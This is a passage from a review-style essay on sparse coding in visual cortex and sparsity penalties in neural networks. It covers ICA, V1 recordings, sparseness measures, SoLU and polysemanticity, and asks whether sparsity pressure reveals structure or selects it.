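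The spherical model in the last row of the table ignores filters. Its probability for a whitened patch depends only on the length of the patch's vector, which is roughly its contrast. It describes the distribution of lengths with two parameters, while ICA's model of the colour patches has more than 10,000. Yet the spherical model improved on random whitening about 1.7 times as much as ICA did for colour images and more than three times as much for grey ones.

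Eichhorn and colleagues also tested ICA's assumption that its components are independent. They shuffled each coefficient separately across patches, which keeps its distribution but removes its dependence on the others, and then mixed the coefficients with a random rotation. The mixtures were close to Gaussian, as sums of many independent quantities are. Without the shuffling, they remained sharply peaked. The coefficients in real images are therefore far from independent, even though ICA had found the most independent ones a linear method can find.

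The spherical model can't be exactly right either. If it were, every rotation would be equally good and ICA would return arbitrary filters, but it consistently returns localised, oriented ones. Natural images favour those filters only slightly. An optimiser will find a shallow minimum as well as a deep one, so a penalty can produce striking structure even when its value barely depends on that structure. We can see from clean-looking filters which solution scored best, but we have to score the alternatives to learn by how much.

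Eichhorn and colleagues think that higher-order structure in images is important for perception and that V1 may well model it, but not mainly through oriented linear filters. They considered whether a small gain in bits might matter a lot for perception, but patches generated from the ICA model looked no more natural than patches from random whitening. They tested only linear transforms with no more filters than pixels. They expected that Olshausen and Field's type of model, which allows more basis functions than pixels and includes a noise term, might fit images as well as the spherical model does.

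### Matching real cells

Sparse coding has better support from detailed comparisons with V1. In 2002, Dario Ringach showed that the filters from the early models were too uniform. In recordings from macaque monkeys, some cells were edge detectors, but others had round receptive fields with no orientation or fields with many parallel stripes.

Rehn and Sommer suspected that the form of Olshausen and Field's penalty explained the mismatch between the model's filters and recorded cells. That penalty limits the overall level of activity, so many neurons can be slightly active at once. Rehn and Sommer instead used an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount for each active neuron. They trained both kinds of model on natural images, with three times as many neurons as inputs, and fitted Gabor functions to the learned filters and to 146 cells recorded in macaques. The L0 model produced blobs, edges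 and many-striped fields in a distribution close to the macaque's, while the original model produced mostly edges. Rehn and Sommer attribute the difference to fewer neurons being active on each patch in the L0 model, so that each neuron learns from a smaller and more narrowly selected set of patches.

They set each model's penalty strength to the value that best matched the recordings. This makes the comparison between the models fair, but it also means that their agreement with the recordings is partly a fit and not purely a prediction.

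In earlier sparse coding models, updating a connection correctly required information about many distant neurons, which real synapses probably lack. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) addressed this problem with three local rules. Input connections strengthen when both ends are active, inhibitory connections grow between neurons that fire together, and each neuron adjusts its threshold to maintain a low target firing rate. The network's 1,536 spiking neurons produced an average of only 75 spikes in total per 256-pixel image patch, and their filters spanned the range of shapes in the macaque data.

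Covering the range of shapes is a weaker result than reproducing how common each shape is. The variety may also not depend on counting active neurons. Zylberberg and colleagues note that a sparse code with four times as many units as pixels can show the same qualitative variety, and the modeller chooses the dictionary size.

Sparse coding predicts how neurons respond as well as the shapes of their filters. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field's follow-up paper on the same model, shows that each neuron's response should depart slightly from a linear sum of its inputs. This happens because the model has more basis functions than it needs to represent the images, so overlapping functions compete. The effect could explain the weak nonlinearities found in real simple cells.

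Experiments on animals raised with abnormal vision test whether such models respond correctly to a change in their input. In *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013) collected results from cats raised under six abnormal conditions, filtered pairs of left-eye and right-eye images to imitate each condition, and trained three sparse models on them. All three reproduced the main changes. For example, when only one eye at a time received a clear image, one model's share of neurons driven by a single eye rose from 17% to 89%. Hubel and Wiesel had found 91% in cats, although another study found 55%. In the simulation of cats that saw mostly horizontal stripes, neurons tuned to horizontal became more common and more sharply tuned. Experiments had given conflicting results about the sharpening, but *Supranormal orientation selectivity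 of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals* describes the same effect in kittens whose goggles restricted the orientations they saw.

Experience cannot be the whole explanation, because cats have structured receptive fields before their eyes open. Hunt and colleagues had to mix 10% normal images into the striped conditions to keep the oriented filters from collapsing, and they suggest that these images may stand in for the structure that exists before eye opening. The results show that V1 adapts to the statistics of what an animal sees, but all three of their models were sparse, and a model with a different objective might have adapted in the same way.

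As a sharper test, Hunt and colleagues proposed raising animals on noise in which a few pixels are very bright or dark and the rest are near grey. Their models predict that these animals will develop small, mostly unoriented receptive fields, even if half of the input is natural scenes. Gaussian noise should have much less effect.

### Other routes to the same filters

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, explain why so many models of V1 give similar answers. They show that sparse coding with a single neuron, common ICA algorithms and several standard models of synaptic change all adjust a neuron's weights w in essentially the same way:

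Δw ∝ x f(w·x)

where x is the input and f is a nonlinear function that differs between models. This rule climbs towards weights that maximise the average of F(w·x), where F is the integral of f. On whitened natural images, a localised, oriented filter gives responses with longer tails than other filters do, with many values near zero and a few very large ones. Any f that favours long tails will therefore select such filters. Brito and Gerstner compared five common choices of f, and localised, oriented filters came out best for all of them.

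The objective still matters in one respect, because the same images produced random-looking patterns when Brito and Gerstner reversed the sign of f. They estimate that roughly half of all possible functions favour long tails and the other half do the opposite. *Sparse models for Computer Vision* (2017) puts more emphasis on the settings of sparse priors, which it says have a major effect on whether edge-like filters emerge. This is compatible with Brito and Gerstner's finding that each function works only within a certain range of settings.

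In Brito and Gerstner's simulations, even a single neuron learned a localised filter, so localised filters do not require a population in which few neurons are active. Competition between neurons mainly made the filters differ from one another. How the images were prepared affected the filters more than the choice of f did. With imperfect whitening, small networks learned broad filters like those of PCA, and localised ones appeared only in a network of 1,000 neurons. For all five functions, the model also reproduced the loss of receptive fields that respond to both eyes in animals with misaligned eyes. This supports the suspicion that rearing experiments cannot single out one objective.

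Filters like those of V1 can also arise without a sparsity penalty. Xiong, Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues (2015), in *Diversity priors for learning early visual features*, trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple two-layer probabilistic network, with a penalty on similarity between its filters. The resulting filters resembled those of V1, and the activity became about as sparse as in networks trained with an explicit sparsity penalty. Rehn and Sommer mention that similar filters also result from training for responses that change slowly over time in video, or for codes that tolerate shifts and changes of scale. Predictive coding, in which a network repeatedly corrects its own estimate of the image, can produce them too. *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* (2017) derives filters close to those of V1 from symmetry requirements, without any statistical model of images.

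Supervised image recognition is the most relevant case for artificial networks. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, point to AlexNet, an image classifier that learned localised filters in its first layer without an explicit sparsity term. The network's capacity also affects the filters it learns. Lindsey, Ganguli and Deny (2018), in *Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code*, trained networks to classify objects and found oriented filters when the early layers had many more neurons than the image had pixels. With very narrow early layers, the filters were round, with a centre and an opposing surround, like those of cells in the retina.

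Lufkin and colleagues studied how localisation arises in small networks that learn to distinguish inputs with long-range correlations from inputs with short-range ones. Localised weights appeared when the input values were far from Gaussian, but not when they were Gaussian. In their theory, the inputs that most strongly promote localisation take only the values +1 and −1, so they are not sparse. The theory also predicts no localisation for elliptical data, a family that includes the spherical model, even when the data have heavy tails, and their simulations agreed. Localised filters therefore indicate that the data are neither Gaussian nor elliptical, but they do not prove that a few sparse components generated the data. Orientation may need a separate explanation.

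Pruning can have the same effect. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) describes localised receptive fields that emerge in fully connected networks as researchers repeatedly remove the smallest weights. The training loss has no sparsity penalty, but pruning is itself a form of sparsity pressure, so this is weaker evidence than AlexNet that the structure can arise without such pressure.

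The agreement between all these methods is good evidence that localised, oriented filters reflect something in natural images. The evidence would be stronger if the methods were independent, but many of them share a learning rule, and several studies used Olshausen and Field's photographs or their method of filtering them. Classification and the symmetry argument are more independent, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

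The same agreement weakens the case that V1 has oriented filters because it maximises sparsity. If a dozen objectives predict the same filters, finding them in the brain gives little reason to prefer one objective over another. Brito and Gerstner conclude that oriented filters alone cannot distinguish between theories, and that even the variety of filter shapes is doubtful evidence because it changes with network size and how the images are prepared.

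Whether sparsity pressure appears to reveal structure or select it depends on how much detail we ask for. The general type of filter seems to be revealed, since it depends on the images and appears in networks trained without sparsity pressure. The exact mix of blobs, edges and stripes looks more like the result of selection, since it changes with the form of the penalty and the number of units even when the images stay the same. Similarly, an SAE user who finds a recognisable type of latent in several dictionaries has good evidence for the type, but much weaker evidence that any one dictionary has the right list of latents.

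## Whether the brain itself pushes towards sparse activity

We can't tell from the shapes of V1's filters whether the visual cortex favours sparse activity, but neuroscientists have also measured the activity directly. Most recordings from V1 find it fairly sparse, though researchers disagree about why. Learning and cortical circuits may push firing to be sparse, perhaps because spikes use energy. Sparse firing may also be a by-product of selectivity, since a neuron that responds only to one kind of curve in one small part of the view will be quiet most of the time, however it became selective.

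### Lifetime and population sparseness

Lifetime sparseness describes how one neuron responds to many stimuli, and population sparseness describes how many neurons respond to one stimulus. The most common measure of either comes from Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, in a form that William Vinje and Jack Gallant later refined:

S = (1 − (Σ|rᵢ|/N)² / (Σrᵢ²/N)) / (1 − 1/N)

The rᵢ are N firing rates. For lifetime sparseness, they are one neuron's rates across N stimuli, and for population sparseness, they are the rates of N neurons in response to one stimulus. S is 0 when all the rates are equal and 1 when all but one are zero. In a large sample, S is 0.5 if the rates follow an exponential distribution.

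For the rates 5, 1, 1 and 1, the square of the mean is 4 and the mean of the squares is 7, so S is (1 − 4/7)/(3/4), or 0.57. Doubling every rate leaves S unchanged, but adding 2 to each of the original rates reduces it to 0.21. Steady background firing therefore makes a population look less sparse even if its response to the stimulus stays the same.

The two kinds of sparseness can come apart, as they do for four neurons that each see four images:

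| Firing pattern | Population sparseness | Lifetime sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| A different neuron fires at 5 for each image, the others at 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| The same neuron fires at 5 for every image, the others at 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| All four fire at 5 for one image and at 1 for the rest | 0 | 0.57 |

If the same few neurons respond in the same way to every image, the population looks sparse but carries no information about the image. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, call this pseudosparseness. They measure it as the average correlation between a population's responses to different stimuli, which is 0 if each stimulus activates a different random set of neurons and 1 if the pattern never changes. In recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex, including V1, this correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. Part of the population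 sparseness in such recordings therefore arises because some neurons are more active than others whatever the animal sees.

### Ferrets growing up and rats under anaesthesia

A high sparseness score is hard to interpret without a comparison, so Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, looked at how sparseness changes over time. They first trained a standard sparse coding model on natural images and confirmed that its activity became steadily sparser as it learned. If V1 learns the same way, its activity should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience.

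They tested this in 15 ferrets, aged from eye opening, at about 29 days, to adulthood at 151 days. Each ferret watched scenes from a movie while 16 electrodes recorded from V1. All three measures of sparseness fell with age. The rank correlation with age was −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for activity sparseness, which is the share of neurons below a threshold. The neurons also became more dependent on one another with age, whereas a code that removes redundancy should make them less dependent.

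Berkes and colleagues based their second test on how a sparse code selects between explanations of an image. Suppose the activities of two units, combined as x₁ + 1.3x₂, must add up to an input of 2. Activities of 1 and 0.77 would work, but so would 2 and 0, or 0 and 1.54, which each use only one unit. The units have to compete through the connections between them to reach one of these sparse answers. When Berkes and colleagues weakened the connections in their model, sparseness fell.

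Low doses of the anaesthetic isoflurane seem to disrupt such connections within the cortex, along with feedback from higher areas, while leaving the incoming visual signal mostly intact. If V1's circuits actively enforce sparseness, anaesthesia should therefore make its activity less sparse. Berkes and colleagues recorded from three adult rats watching a film shot by someone walking in the woods, and all three measures of sparseness instead rose as the dose increased. The response to a flashing light stood out from the background noise about as well as before, so the visual signal was still reaching the cortex.

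Both results have weaknesses. Each electrode picked up several cells at once, which makes activity look less sparse than it is. Berkes and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons between conditions, but that assumes the electrodes picked up similar numbers of cells in each condition. Anaesthesia also reduced overall firing, and losing a constant background of firing raises the Treves–Rolls score by itself, as in the example above. This probably doesn't fully explain the higher score under anaesthesia, because activity sparseness rose too, and Berkes and colleagues describe that measure as unaffected by such shifts.

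Evidence from awake monkeys points the other way. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* (Ito, Joana and colleagues, 2022) compared how 217 V1 neurons responded when images were flashed on a screen and when the monkeys explored the same images by moving their eyes. More neurons responded during free viewing, 86% compared with 53%, yet lifetime sparseness increased in the upper layers of the cortex and did not change significantly in the others. Ito and colleagues attribute the sharper responses to predictions fed back from higher areas. Berkes and colleagues had suggested that feedback makes activity less sparse, so the effect of feedback may depend on the layer and on what the animal is doing.

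### A sparse coding model that becomes less sparse

In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) questioned the prediction that had made the ferret result look like a serious problem for sparse coding. They used the spiking network with local learning rules described earlier, in which each neuron adjusts its threshold to reach a target firing rate. During training, the network settles at a level of sparseness that depends on its parameters, so sparseness falls if it starts above that level and rises if it starts below.

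Zylberberg and DeWeese ran the same model twice, with the same images, learning rates and target firing rate. One run began with high thresholds and strong inhibition between neurons, so hardly any neurons fired. As the thresholds came down, activity became less sparse. The other run began with low thresholds and weak inhibition, and its activity became sparser. Both runs ended with similar levels of sparseness and with localised, oriented filters. The researchers compared the filters with 250 receptive fields recorded in macaques and found no significant difference between the two runs in how well the filters matched.

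Olshausen and Field's original model can also become either more or less sparse as it learns. Zylberberg and DeWeese ran its published code and changed only the size of the initial random filters. Small filters need large coefficients to reconstruct an image, and the penalty on large coefficients switches many units off. A model with small initial filters is therefore very sparse at first and becomes less sparse as the filters grow. When the initial filters are large, activity is spread across many units at first and becomes sparser.

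This reconciles sparse coding with the ferret data but makes the theory harder to test. If sparseness can rise or fall during learning, a rise in the ferrets would not have been good evidence for the theory either. Zylberberg and DeWeese accept this and call such trends "not very informative about the objective function". The final level of sparseness is also a weak test, because a free parameter sets it in both models. Zylberberg and colleagues had noted in their earlier paper that there is no obvious absolute standard for how sparse cortical activity should be.

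The explanation requires neural activity in young ferrets to start out sparser than in adults. In the spiking model, high thresholds or strong inhibition would cause this, and experimenters could look for either. The anaesthesia result is harder to explain this way, because it compares different states of an adult brain and does not depend on where learning began. Zylberberg and DeWeese list it among the remaining challenges for sparse coding, along with the growing correlations between neurons.

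### Sparse firing without a sparsity goal

If sparse firing is a by-product, a network that nobody designed or trained to be sparse should be able to produce it. Pehlevan and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, built such a network by connecting excitatory and inhibitory spiking neurons at random. Sparse firing seems unlikely here at first, because when a neuron adds up K random inputs, the total grows in proportion to K, but differences between neurons grow only with √K. With 400 inputs, the differences are about 5% of the total, so the neurons should all respond similarly.

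Strong synapses and inhibition solve this problem. Inhibition cancels most of the average input and leaves the differences, so only some neurons receive enough input to fire strongly. The excitatory neurons reached a population sparseness of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, without learning or any penalty on activity. However, the signals entering the network already had a sparseness of 0.75. The simulation therefore shows that random wiring can preserve sparseness and selectivity, but not that it can create them from dense input.

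Development can also make activity sparser for reasons that have little to do with efficient coding. Before a mouse's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity cross its visual cortex, and some involve nearly every neuron. *Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex* (Wosniack, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which these large events become weaker when the cortex has recently been active. In the model, this adaptation keeps connection strengths within a working range and makes spontaneous activity sparser over development. The paper also reports evidence of the same adaptation in recordings from mice.

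Sparsity can also cause selectivity. Blättler and Hahnloser (2011), in *An Efficient Coding Hypothesis Links Sparsity and Selectivity of Neural Responses*, penalised firing in model neurons trained on many renditions of one bird's song and a few of other birds' songs. The penalty made the neurons selective. So even if sparse firing and selectivity always occur together, we cannot infer from that alone which produced the other.

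### How sparse the cortex is

Barth and Poulet (2012), in *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, reviewed recordings from the primary sensory areas and concluded that a minority of neurons fires most of the spikes. Firing is rarest in the upper layers, where some cells are silent. But voltage changes below the firing threshold are not sparse in those layers, and many cells receive input that never becomes a spike. Similarly, even the most selective neurons in Pehlevan and Sompolinsky's random network receive broadly tuned input, and much of their selectivity comes from the threshold.

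Later imaging studies could record far more neurons at once. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed 2,250 natural images to two awake macaques while recording calcium signals from 1,225 neurons in one and 982 in the other. On average, an image drove only about 0.5% of the neurons above half of their own peak response. Constantly active neurons cannot explain this, because each neuron was measured against its own peak and most responded strongly to at least one image.

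Tang and colleagues also report that each neuron responded strongly to about 0.5% of the images on average. They take the agreement between this figure and the average share of neurons responding strongly to each image as evidence that lifetime and population sparseness are comparable. But the two averages had to agree, because both equal the total number of strong responses divided by the number of neuron-image pairs.

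The 0.5% figure also depends on the criterion. If a neuron's responses to 2,250 images followed an exponential distribution, it would exceed half its own peak for only about 2% of them, because the largest of so many responses is usually far above the average. With 75 images, the share would be about 10%. The monkeys' neurons were therefore sparser than an exponential distribution would predict, but by less than the 0.5% alone suggests.

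Weak responses also carried information about the image. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which of 2,250 images a monkey had seen, and it was right 54% of the time for one animal and 38% for the other. Keeping only the strongest 0.5% of responses reduced this to 28% and 21%, still far above the chance level of 0.04%. The decoder needed the top 30–40% of responses to get close to its original accuracy, so anyone who looked only at the few strongly active neurons would miss about half of what the decoder could use.

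The cortex appears less sparse in the most recent evidence. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from macaque V1 and from V4, a later visual area. They trained deep networks to predict each neuron's responses, then used the networks to estimate its response to 1.2 million images. The neurons formed a continuum from very sparse to not sparse at all. About 70% of the analysed V1 neurons and 80% of the analysed V4 neurons had response distributions less skewed than an exponential distribution.

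These less sparse neurons tended to have a higher baseline firing rate, which some images raised and others lowered. Both kinds of image had a recognisable structure. One neuron might fire more for a certain curve and less for a certain texture. Karantzas and colleagues suggest that this lets a single neuron carry more information, since a drop in its firing is as meaningful as a rise. A label based only on the images that excite such a neuron would leave out the images that suppress it.

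The two macaque studies may have reached different results partly because they recorded at different depths. Tang and colleagues imaged layer 2, which lies in the part of the cortex where Barth and Poulet found the sparsest activity, while the probes in the newer study sampled neurons at a range of depths. The methods also have different biases. Tang and colleagues suspect that it is difficult to isolate the small, densely packed cells of the upper layers with electrodes, whereas the newer study relies heavily on predicted responses.

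### What sparse codes give up

Even if the cortex could be sparser, that might not be better. Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, argue that neuroscientists overlooked the disadvantages of sparse coding and came close to a consensus that it has only advantages. The most serious disadvantage, in their view, is weaker generalisation. Suppose an animal learns that a smell predicts food by strengthening the connections from the ten neurons that the smell activates. If a similar smell activates eight of the same neurons, it will produce about 80% of the learned response. If the code is sparser and the similar smell activates ten different neurons, the animal has to learn about it from scratch.

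Spanne and Jörntell also dispute that fast learning and a large memory require sparse coding. They argue that inhibitory neurons and silent synapses, which have no effect until learning switches them on, can together provide both. They consider the experimental support for sparse coding questionable, but later imaging results make it hard to deny that firing in the upper layers of V1 is sparse. Their argument about generalisation doesn't depend on this, because it concerns whether more sparseness is always better.

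The fruit fly stores memories of smells in its mushroom body, where about 2,000 Kenyon cells encode odours sparsely. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (2024) explains why one cell per odour would be a poor design. The fly could represent only 2,000 odours, and it would miss an odour whenever the relevant cell failed to respond. Some overlap also helps the fly recognise noisy versions of the same smell. Natural selection could therefore favour a moderately sparse code, which balances several goals. A model that only minimises activity would leave out most of them.

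Neurons that respond to combinations of variables can be useful for a different reason. The best-known examples are in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and short-term memory, where many neurons have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to mixtures of the stimulus, the task and what the animal remembers. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed such neurons in monkeys performing a memory task. As *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains, they showed that nonlinear mixing gives the population code more dimensions, so a simple readout can make many more distinctions.

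For example, suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, and an animal should respond when exactly one of them is 1. If one neuron carries a and another carries b, a readout that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the two cannot separate the cases where the animal should respond from those where it shouldn't. A third neuron that carries a + b doesn't help, because the readout can already compute that sum. But if the third neuron carries the product ab, the readout can compute a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when the animal should respond and 0 otherwise. There are 16 ways to divide the four combinations of a and b into "respond" and "don't respond". The readout can make 14 of these divisions with the two pure neurons, and all 16 once the mixed neuron is added.

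Many mixed neurons respond in a wide range of conditions, which makes it hard to give each one a single label. They resemble the polysemantic neurons of artificial networks, though their mixing is useful in itself and not just a way to save space. A penalty that made every neuron respond to only one variable would remove the third neuron from the example, and the simple readout could no longer do the task.

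Mixed selectivity can also be sparse. The product neuron above responds in only one of four cases. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) describes something similar in mice that had to combine a memory with what they saw to find a reward. Some neurons responded to only one type of trial, and a relatively small number of them represented the reward's direction accurately. Sparsity pressure could therefore favour some mixed neurons, and a sparse neuron may still represent a combination that is hard to name.

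Mixing also makes generalisation harder, since a code that separates every combination treats similar situations as different. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) compares this high-dimensional code with a simpler one that generalises better, and finds that the prefrontal code became lower-dimensional as monkeys learned. Random wiring can produce mixed selectivity, but Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that it only partly accounts for the mixing in prefrontal recordings. Learning appears to adjust the amount of mixing to suit the task.

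### Inferring the cause from the result

Sparse activity in an adult brain is weak evidence about how it became sparse. Buchan (2019), in *Stimulus selectivity and brain state underlie sparse activity in mouse*, notes that responses can look sparse because they vary from trial to trial, or because of anaesthesia or the animal's general state. For example, *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* (2020) reports sparse responses in mouse V1, but the mice were under anaesthesia, which raised sparseness in Berkes and colleagues' rats. Random wiring and the regulation of firing rates could also explain sparse activity, and none of these explanations requires sparseness to be the goal.

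To show that sparsity pressure causes sparse activity, researchers would have to change the pressure while keeping everything else the same. This is very difficult in an animal, because nobody can change how much energy a spike uses without affecting much else. It is easy in an artificial network, because researchers can train an otherwise identical network without the sparsity penalty. Without that comparison, they may overestimate how much of a network's sparsity comes from the penalty, since ordinary transformers can also develop sparse activity.

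## Penalising activations during training

Applying an L1 penalty to a network's activations during training, rather than to a description of a finished network, changes the network's weights and may change how it computes its answers.

Suppose a layer of ReLU neurons has activations aᵢ, and training minimises the task loss L plus λΣ|aᵢ|. If neuron i is active on an input x, one step of gradient descent changes its weights by

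Δwᵢ = −η(∂L/∂aᵢ + λ)x

where η sets the size of the step. The first term in the brackets strengthens the neuron's response to x if a higher activation would reduce the task loss. The second term weakens the response by a fixed amount, whatever the neuron contributes. A neuron therefore tends to keep firing only where an extra unit of activation reduces the task loss by at least λ.

Under a top-k rule, only the k most active neurons learn from an input. This often makes them more likely to be in the top k for similar inputs, so neurons specialise. A neuron that is never in the top k doesn't change, and researchers call it dead. Neurons can also compete through the activation function, with strongly active neurons suppressing weaker ones.

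A dense twin may lack readable neurons in all these cases, so comparing the two networks' performance and size helps to distinguish selecting a readable solution from creating one. If the penalised network does the task as well as its twin at the same size, several good solutions were available and the pressure selected one. If it does worse, or needs many more neurons to do as well, the readable solution was at a disadvantage in ordinary training, and it is more accurate to say that the pressure created it.

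### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the MLP layers of Anthropic's transformers with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

SoLU multiplies each input xᵢ by its softmax, which gives each neuron a share of a fixed total, with most of it going to the largest inputs. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. It therefore shrinks a feature spread over several neurons much more than one carried by a single neuron, which pushes training towards aligning features with neurons.

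Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the larger ones lost more performance. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalisation (LayerNorm) after SoLU. This step subtracts the layer's average activation and divides by the standard deviation. With LayerNorm added, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

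To measure readability, some of the researchers rated 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 pieces of text on which it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer models, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. The researchers rated 60 neurons from each of these two models, so the gap is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

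The ratings included a control model with LayerNorm but no SoLU, trained at one size. It scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so LayerNorm may account for part of the improvement.

LayerNorm may also have let the network keep features that SoLU was supposed to discourage. Suppose half of 1,000 neurons have an input of 1 and the other half 0. SoLU reduces the ones to about 0.0015, far too small to appear among any neuron's strongest activations. LayerNorm then rescales the vector so that the two halves become +1 and −1, and later layers can easily use the pattern. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this happened in their models. One of them sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, unrelated examples were much more common among the weak activations. The check was informal and not blind,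 but the difference was large.

The raters looked at activations before LayerNorm. LayerNorm cancels any overall scaling of its input, so a network with the activation xᵢ · exp(xᵢ), without the division by Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), would produce the same outputs. But different examples could activate its neurons most strongly, because the divisor varies from token to token. Some of the improvement in the raters' scores may therefore come from looking at activations before LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the rating method, because a neuron with one clear theme when it fires strongly may have several when it fires weakly.

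SoLU with LayerNorm looks like selection, because the models performed about as well as their dense counterparts and had more neurons with a clear main theme. But because of the hidden features, the selected solution may be only partly readable. The drop in performance without LayerNorm suggests that removing the mixed features altogether would make the models worse. Elhage and colleagues took the recovery in performance with LayerNorm as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

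### Whether networks need selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, had already tested whether image classifiers need neurons that favour one class of image. They scored each unit with a class-selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. The full formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A unit scores 1 if it responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted α times the network's average index from the training loss, so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it.

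For ResNet18, a standard image network, they trained 20 copies at each setting on a dataset called Tiny ImageNet:

| Setting | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| α = −3 | 0.12 | About the same as with no penalty |
| α = −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| α = 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| α = 5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

Even the smallest positive setting reduced accuracy. In a second network, ResNet20, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by around two percentage points.

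Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the networks had only shifted their selectivity from single units to combinations of units. They searched for the weighted combinations with the highest possible selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had become less selective overall.

These networks did not need as many class-selective units as ordinary training gave them, so finding such units in a dense network is weak evidence that the network depends on them. But class selectivity is only one kind of readability. A unit that responds to fur and is equally active for half of the classes would score only about 0.33, even though a person could easily label it. The experiment does not show whether networks need readable neurons in this broader sense.

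The regulariser is also not a sparsity penalty. At α = 0.7, where accuracy had already fallen, most units were still active on at least 80% of images, and Leavitt and Morcos ruled out sparsity as the cause of the drop. The results at negative α show that ordinary training produces one level of selectivity out of a range at which the network works. Raising α above zero creates extra selectivity but greatly reduces accuracy.

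### Mixed neurons with room to spare

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues explain how polysemantic neurons can arise by accident, even when there is no shortage of neurons. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

It can happen in a small autoencoder with n features, m neurons and an L1 penalty on the activations. Let Wᵢₖ be the strength with which feature i uses neuron k. As long as the features don't interfere with each other, and leaving out constants, each nonzero strength changes during training at the rate

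d|Wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the vector of all the strengths for feature i. Growth is proportional to the current strength, but the penalty is the same for all, so strong connections grow while weak ones shrink to zero. Eventually one neuron represents the feature, usually the neuron that happened to have the strongest connection at the start.

In a network with m neurons, two features have a 1 in m chance of starting with the same strongest neuron. In about half of these collisions, the connections have opposite signs, so one feature pushes the neuron up and the other pushes it down. A ReLU at the output can then distinguish them, and nothing forces them onto different neurons. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons and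 4 in a network with 4,096. Simulations gave results close to this estimate.

In this toy model, the L1 penalty makes each feature settle on one neuron early in training, and sometimes two features settle on the same one. Without the penalty, the network would have no preferred axes, and nothing would push a feature onto its own neuron. Sharing a neuron also adds unusually little to the loss here, because no input contains two features at once. If two features on the same neuron were active together, they would cancel out, which would create pressure during training to separate them. The penalty is not the only possible cause of sharing, since Lecomte and colleagues also find that noise in the neurons can produce incidental polysemanticity.

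Some neurons in language models may only appear polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that the inputs that give this impression often share a word form. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and about money may simply detect the word.

Training choices can determine how many mixed neurons a network has. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection, then trained small networks to recover the features. About 8 features were active at a time, and most of the networks had 1,024 neurons. To test each neuron, they presented the features one at a time and called the neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response across them.

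Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another 5 had two. At low rates, most neurons were polysemantic.

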